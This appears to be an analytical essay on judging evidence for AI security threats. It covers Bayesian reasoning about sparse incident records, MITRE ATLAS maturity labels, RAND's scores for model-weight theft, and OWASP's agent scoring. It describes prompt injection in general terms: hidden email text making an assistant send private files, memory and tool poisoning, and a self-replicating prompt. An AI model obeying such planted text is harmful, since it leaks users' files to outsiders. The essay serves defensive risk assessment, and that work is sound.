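A lack of recorded incidents is evidence that attacks are rare only to the extent that common attacks would have been recorded. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. Let C mean that prompt injection attacks are common, R that they are rare, and F that the databases contain few of them.

P(C given F) = P(F given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(F given C) × P(C) + P(F given R) × P(R)]

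The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a security chief starts with even odds that attacks are common, and thinks that if attacks are rare, there is a 95% chance of few incident records. She then has to estimate how likely few records would be if attacks were common.

If the databases are bad at recording prompt injection, common attacks might leave few records 70% of the time. The calculation is then 0.70 × 0.50 ÷ (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50), which is about 0.42. The low count therefore lowers her estimate only slightly, from 50% to 42%.

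If the databases record these attacks well, common attacks might leave few records only 10% of the time, and her estimate falls to about 10%. The count is the same in both cases, so her estimates differ only because of how well she thinks the databases work.

Her conclusion also depends on what she believed at the start. Someone who was 90% sure that attacks were common would still be 87% sure in the first case, but only 49% sure in the second. Two people can therefore accept the same records and mathematics and still disagree about the threat. They would make more progress by studying how attacks get into the databases than by arguing about the total.

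A successful prompt injection attack is counted only if the victim notices it, someone makes it public, a database accepts the report, and a classifier labels it correctly. If the chances of these four steps are 30%, 20%, 50% and 60%, 1,000 successful attacks produce 18 records. If the chances are 80%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the same 1,000 attacks produce 324.

"Common attacks" can mean frequent attempts or frequent successes. If defenses are strong, a low incident count is weak evidence against frequent attempts, because most would fail before anyone reported them. It can still be good evidence that successful attacks are rare. OWASP's defense effect makes sense as a claim about attempts, but it also implies that successes are uncommon where defenses are good.

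Several years of low counts may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. If each year were an independent test with the 70% and 95% figures, three of them would lower an even chance to about 29%. But if the counts are low because the databases are poorly suited to prompt injection, the same flaw affects every year, and the second and third years add almost no evidence.

A company can estimate part of this. The security chief could have testers send her mail assistant 100 hidden instructions that they know will work, with dummy files as the target, without warning the team that monitors it. If the team notices only five, a year without an alarm is weak evidence that nobody has stolen anything this way. It is much stronger evidence if the team notices 90, provided that real attackers are no harder to spot than the testers.

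## How a framework can list a threat and show how strong the evidence is

An editor who lists the invoice attack early can avoid overstating it by publishing the evidence alongside the entry. A security chief can then see that researchers have made the attack work but nobody has documented a theft, and decide how much that matters.

### Maturity labels in ATLAS

MITRE began labeling the techniques in its ATLAS catalogue as feasible, demonstrated or realized in September 2025, with version 5.0.0 of the data. Without the labels, a method from a single academic paper looks the same as one that attackers already use. The catalogue then held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. The labels are in a data file that anyone can download, so a company can sort the techniques by level or count how many are at each one. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter,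 2026) describes a newer filter that sorts them on the website.

By MITRE's definitions, one good piece of evidence is enough for each level. But when MITRE announced the field, it didn't explain how a technique moves up a level, including who decides and how many sources they need. A new case study is probably the usual trigger. Outsiders can propose case studies through the website, and MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a correction shouldn't take long.

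Memory poisoning shows how much judgment it can take to assign a label. MITRE added the technique in the same release as the labels. A laboratory test that plants a false note in an agent's memory would qualify it as "feasible", and the demonstration that changed Gemini's stored memory would qualify it as "demonstrated", because Gemini is a real product. The "summarize with AI" buttons, which companies used to try to plant advertising in assistants' memories, are harder to classify.

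To call the technique "realized" on that evidence, an editor has to decide whether such a company is a threat actor and whether an attempt that may have had no effect counts as an incident. CISA counts failed attempts for its own catalogue, but MITRE's definition leaves that question open. A reader who sees only the word "realized" can't tell what the editor decided.

Sub-techniques need their own labels because a broad entry is easier to call realized than a narrow one. insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an independent copy of the ATLAS entry, lists prompt injection as realized. But attackers may never have used triggered prompt injection, a sub-technique in which the planted instruction takes effect only after a user action or system event.

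### RAND's scores for different attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report.

RAND could list an attack if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if a majority of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified that real cases existed, even though the evidence was not public. ATLAS has no level for such testimony, though MITRE's 2020 paper on ATT&CK had a grade for use reported only in private.

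Outsiders can't check private testimony, but RAND gives a good reason for accepting some of it. Many of its national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Counting only detected attacks would therefore underestimate what the most capable attackers do. The argument is stronger for spies than for ordinary criminals, because a victim is more likely to notice missing money than a copied file.

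RAND gives examples of the attacks it lists but doesn't grade them as ATLAS does, so readers have to work out from the description whether an example involved a real attacker. Under attacks on the machine-learning supply chain, it includes the malicious PyTorch package, which took data from real users. Under model distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's answers, the examples are a Microsoft testing tool and a research study. RAND does warn that real-world examples of AI-specific attacks are scarce, and says most experts agreed that the feasibility of these attacks was very uncertain.

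RAND scores each attack from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state teams. The score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with ordinary defenses. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the stronger two. A company with no reason to fear a government can set those eight aside, but it couldn't identify them from a list without scores.

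Each score reflects whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker could exploit it and whether he would be willing to. A low score may therefore mean that an attack is difficult or just that it isn't worth the trouble. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each operation had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent operations would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

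Averages can hide disagreement too. RAND's experts disagreed about how hard it is to extract a model's weights through ordinary queries, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. If half of them chose 1 and half chose 5, the average would be 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3. RAND describes the disagreement in its text, but a range beside each score would make it much easier to notice.

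### OWASP's severity scores for agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), another OWASP project, scores the severity of weaknesses in agents. In March, Huang (2026) announced the current version in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS starts with the CVSS base score of a published vulnerability, then adds a score for the agent, a threat multiplier and an allowance for defenses.

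The score is a number from 0 to 10. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an independent set of notes, lists the agent's autonomy and the range of tools it can use among the factors that raise the score. The same flaw would therefore score higher in an assistant that sends mail by itself than in one that only writes drafts, whereas a plain list gives both the same entry.

The invoice attack is awkward to score this way because it may not have a CVE number, and so may have no base score. OWASP also scores ten general risks to agents, so the method can work for whole categories, but someone then has to choose the base score.

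Combining threat and severity in one number also hides how strong the evidence is. Suppose an untried attack has a severity of 9 and a threat multiplier of 0.8, while an attack already in use has a severity of 7.2 and a multiplier of 1. Both score 7.2, so a reader can't tell from the score which attack is already in use. Any formula that multiplies the two can produce such a tie.

OWASP ranks the ten general risks by severity, as judged by experts. Tool misuse is first and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions is last, but Agent Goal Hijack is first on OWASP's agentic top ten. The experts may have attributed the harm to the tool that a hijacked agent misuses rather than to the hijacking. A developer who reads both lists needs to know what each order measures.

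OWASP also marks some dangers in these entries as "future unknowns", meaning techniques that few people have documented but that could become important. This is a sensible way to include early warnings, but someone has to keep the labels up to date. The entry on tool misuse describes hidden prompts in a tool's metadata as an emerging unknown. Yet it cites an Invariant Labs warning about tool poisoning, which works in much the same way, and that warning was published almost a year before the current version.

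### Separate trackers and watch lists

Editors can also keep the evidence in a separate document. OWASP's volunteers keep a running table of exploits and incidents involving agents. Each case is dated, so readers can see how recent the latest one is. MITRE investigates some events as they happen. In February 2026 it identified seven new techniques while investigating the AI agent OpenClaw, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, an independent set of notes.

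A tracker can't include an attack that nobody has tried, so it works best alongside a watch list. OWASP's 2021 list for web applications had a short one, a "next steps" page with three problems outside the main ten. A watch list lets editors warn about a threat without pushing another off the main list, but a busy developer may open only the main list.

### Three threats in four orders

Even with perfect evidence, no single ranking of threats would suit every user of a framework. Suppose a company is building its own mail assistant and training it partly on company documents. Its server software has a flaw that lets outsiders skip the login. Attackers are already exploiting it elsewhere, and the vendor has released an update. The company also faces indirect prompt injection and training-data poisoning.

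| Who is using the list | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Login flaw |
| Patching team | Login flaw | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
| Detection team, before the update | Login flaw | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
| Detection team, after the update | Prompt injection | Login flaw | Data poisoning |
| Auditor | Login flaw | Data poisoning | Prompt injection |

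The designer should start with the decisions that will be hardest to reverse. She has to decide now what the assistant can read and send, which determines how much damage a prompt injection can do. Poisoning comes next because removing bad data later could mean retraining the model. The login flaw comes last because an update fixes it without changing the design. A team at BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, reasoned similarly. It looked in ATLAS for attacks on a system that reads outside content and acts on it, found that indirect prompt injection fitted its assistant almost exactly, and built its tests around that attack without needing to know how often criminals use it.

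The patching team needs something to install, so the login flaw comes first. It has an update and attackers are using it, and CISA's catalogue records both facts. Prompt injection is second because the assistant's software may occasionally get a fix for a particular version of the attack. Poisoning is last because the team can't patch training data.

The detection team wants to catch attacks that are in use and that nothing else is stopping. Rahi and colleagues offer a rule for this in their healthcare study. They put a technique in the top tier if at least ten attackers, malware families or campaigns had used it, or at least six if ATT&CK listed no more than two data sources for detecting it. They also put a technique there if it was linked to a flaw that ransomware groups had exploited, however few had used the technique. The lower threshold of six is useful because it gives priority to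 attacks that are easy to miss.

Under any version of this rule, the login flaw comes first until the company installs the update. The team should also check old logs, because an intruder may have got in earlier. After that, prompt injection moves up because no update removes it. Poisoning stays third because a hidden backdoor may show no detectable signs until somebody triggers it.

The auditor has to judge whether the company met its obligations. Leaving a known, exploited flaw open after the deadline is a clear failure, so it comes first. Poisoning comes second because the auditor can ask who was able to change the training data, and the company may not be able to reconstruct a record of this later. Prompt injection is the hardest to judge, since even a well-defended assistant might obey the next injected instruction.

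*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) scores the defenses against each ATLAS technique, using evidence that an auditor can inspect. It limits the score for mandatory defenses to that of the weakest one. If a company is required to limit its AI assistant's permissions and doesn't, an excellent filter can't raise that score.

These orders would be different at another company. For example, a designer who buys a finished model has little control over its training data and might put poisoning last. A framework could publish several orders, or let readers sort threats by cost of late repair, known exploitation and difficulty of detection.

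### What "demonstrated" can cover

A label that covers very different tests can still mislead. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) examines attacks on the files where an agent stores data such as its memory and settings. For some attacks, the researchers had a model change the files during a session, and for others they changed the files directly, as if an intruder had already broken in. The direct method can show what a change would do, but not that an attacker could make it.

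Zenity's test of Microsoft 365 Copilot was much closer to a real attack, because the outsider had no account inside the company. An editor could reasonably label all of these attacks "demonstrated", but readers would learn more from a short description of what the tester already had, such as an account, access to files or a weakened setting.

Researchers also use the same words differently. The study of agents' files uses "realized" for attacks that its researchers carried out themselves, while ATLAS uses it for attacks that involved a threat actor. The scoring framework for auditors uses "feasibility" to mean how exposed a company is, given its defenses, so a technique labeled only "feasible" in ATLAS could get a high feasibility score.

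### Labels that disappear in copies

A label showing how strong the evidence is doesn't help people who read a copy that omits it. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defenses that reproduces entries from ATLAS, and its *LLM Prompt Crafting* page includes the technique's definition but not its maturity level. Other copies keep the level, such as PromptRiskDB, which labels prompt injection as realized. But PromptRiskDB also adds a priority score of 118, which a reader could easily mistake for MITRE's.

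Summaries can make tests look like real incidents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) praises ATLAS for its "real-world case studies" and gives two examples. One is the hijacking of a financial transaction through an office copilot, which matches Zenity's red-team exercise. The other is Morris II, a self-replicating prompt that researchers built and tested themselves. Both are useful demonstrations, but neither is evidence that criminals have used these attacks.

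Compliance checklists make this worse because they usually need a yes or no. The same paper describes a companion report that matches ATLAS threats to controls in NIST SP 800-53, a standard catalogue for US government systems. If a company copies the threats and controls into a spreadsheet, a technique from one laboratory paper gets the same kind of row and tick box as one used in a string of thefts. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* matches its own attacks to ATLAS, ATT&CK and OWASP's categories, but says that the matches "are not themselves empirical attack observations", a warning that few spreadsheets have room for.

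The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), recommends the catalogue partly because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". A shared vocabulary should help teams notice risks, but it can also give them more items to put on a checklist. Editors could reduce this problem by putting the evidence level and its date in each technique's title or code, so that people copy them along with the name.

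### Rules for moving and removing entries

MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. By version 5.4.0, in February 2026, it had 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies, according to LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS*. The number of techniques and sub-techniques per case study fell slightly, from 3.6 to 3.3, so case studies have kept pace. But these totals don't show whether anyone reviews the older entries.

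Maturity levels give editors no reason to remove an entry, because a real attack remains real however long ago it happened. A technique that worked on a chatbot in 2016 could still be rated "realized" after every similar product had disappeared. Editors therefore need dates as well as levels, and should decide in advance what new evidence would move an entry up, down or off the list.

Removal should also be reversible. In October 2026 MITRE restored an ATT&CK technique that had last appeared in version 11, from 2022, and that covers delivering malicious phone apps. An editor can easily restore a retired entry if it is kept in an archive with the reason for retiring it. MITRE also published the changes in a form that software can read, so a company that has copied the catalogue can update its copy automatically.

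An entry for the invoice attack that followed these rules might look like this. The conditions for moving and reviewing it are only suggestions.

| Part of the entry | Invoice attack |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send private files to an outsider |
| Level | Demonstrated |
| Strongest evidence | EchoLeak, June 2025, on Microsoft 365 Copilot; Microsoft fixed the flaw |
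| What the attacker needed | The ability to email an employee |
| Documented criminal use | None |
| Likelihood in the next year | Experts' range of estimates, with the date |
| Harm if it works | Loss of any file the assistant can reach |
| Move up if | Someone documents a malicious attempt, including one against a decoy |
| Review if | Two years pass without a successful test on a current product |
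| Archive if | Common assistants can no longer send files without approval |

Likelihood and harm have separate rows so that a reader who disagrees with one can still use the other. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* likewise gives each technique one score for feasibility and another for impact.

This takes work because someone has to repeat tests on new products, and volunteers may prefer to write new entries. Editors could start with the ten or twenty entries that readers use most and mark the rest as unreviewed. Companies could then at least tell which judgments are current.

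### Spending a fixed budget

Clear evidence labels can settle much of the argument about whether to list a threat early. A reader who wants only attacks seen in the wild can filter out everything below "realized", and a designer can keep the full list. Labels are much less help when a security chief with a limited budget has to choose between defending against a proven small threat and an unproven large one.

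Suppose the proven threat has a 30% chance of costing the company $200,000 this year, an expected loss of $60,000. A theft through the mail assistant would cost $10 million, but nobody knows how likely it is. If the chance is 0.6%, the expected losses are equal.

She also has to consider how much the money would reduce each risk. If spending it on the proven threat halved that risk, it would save $30,000 on average. If spending it on the assistant reduced the risk of theft by only a tenth, the chance of theft would have to be 3% for the savings to be equal. The chance of an attack that researchers have demonstrated but criminals haven't used could easily be higher or lower than that.

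A security chief who thinks criminals will keep stealing passwords because it is cheaper might put the chance of the listed attack at 0.1%. Another who expects them to switch as agents gain access to more files might say 5%. They can agree on all the evidence in the entry and still spend money differently. Even if they agreed on the chance, one might protect the assistant because a $10 million loss would close her company, while the other's company could survive it.

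The security chief can make the choice easier by looking for a control that reduces both risks, such as restricting which files any program on the server can open. She could also spend a little of the money on a decoy mailbox with an assistant and some worthless files. A few serious attempts to steal the files would be a good reason to raise her estimate. A year without attempts would be weaker evidence, because criminals might not have found the decoy. She would then still have to decide how much to spend on defending against an attack that nobody had tried against her.
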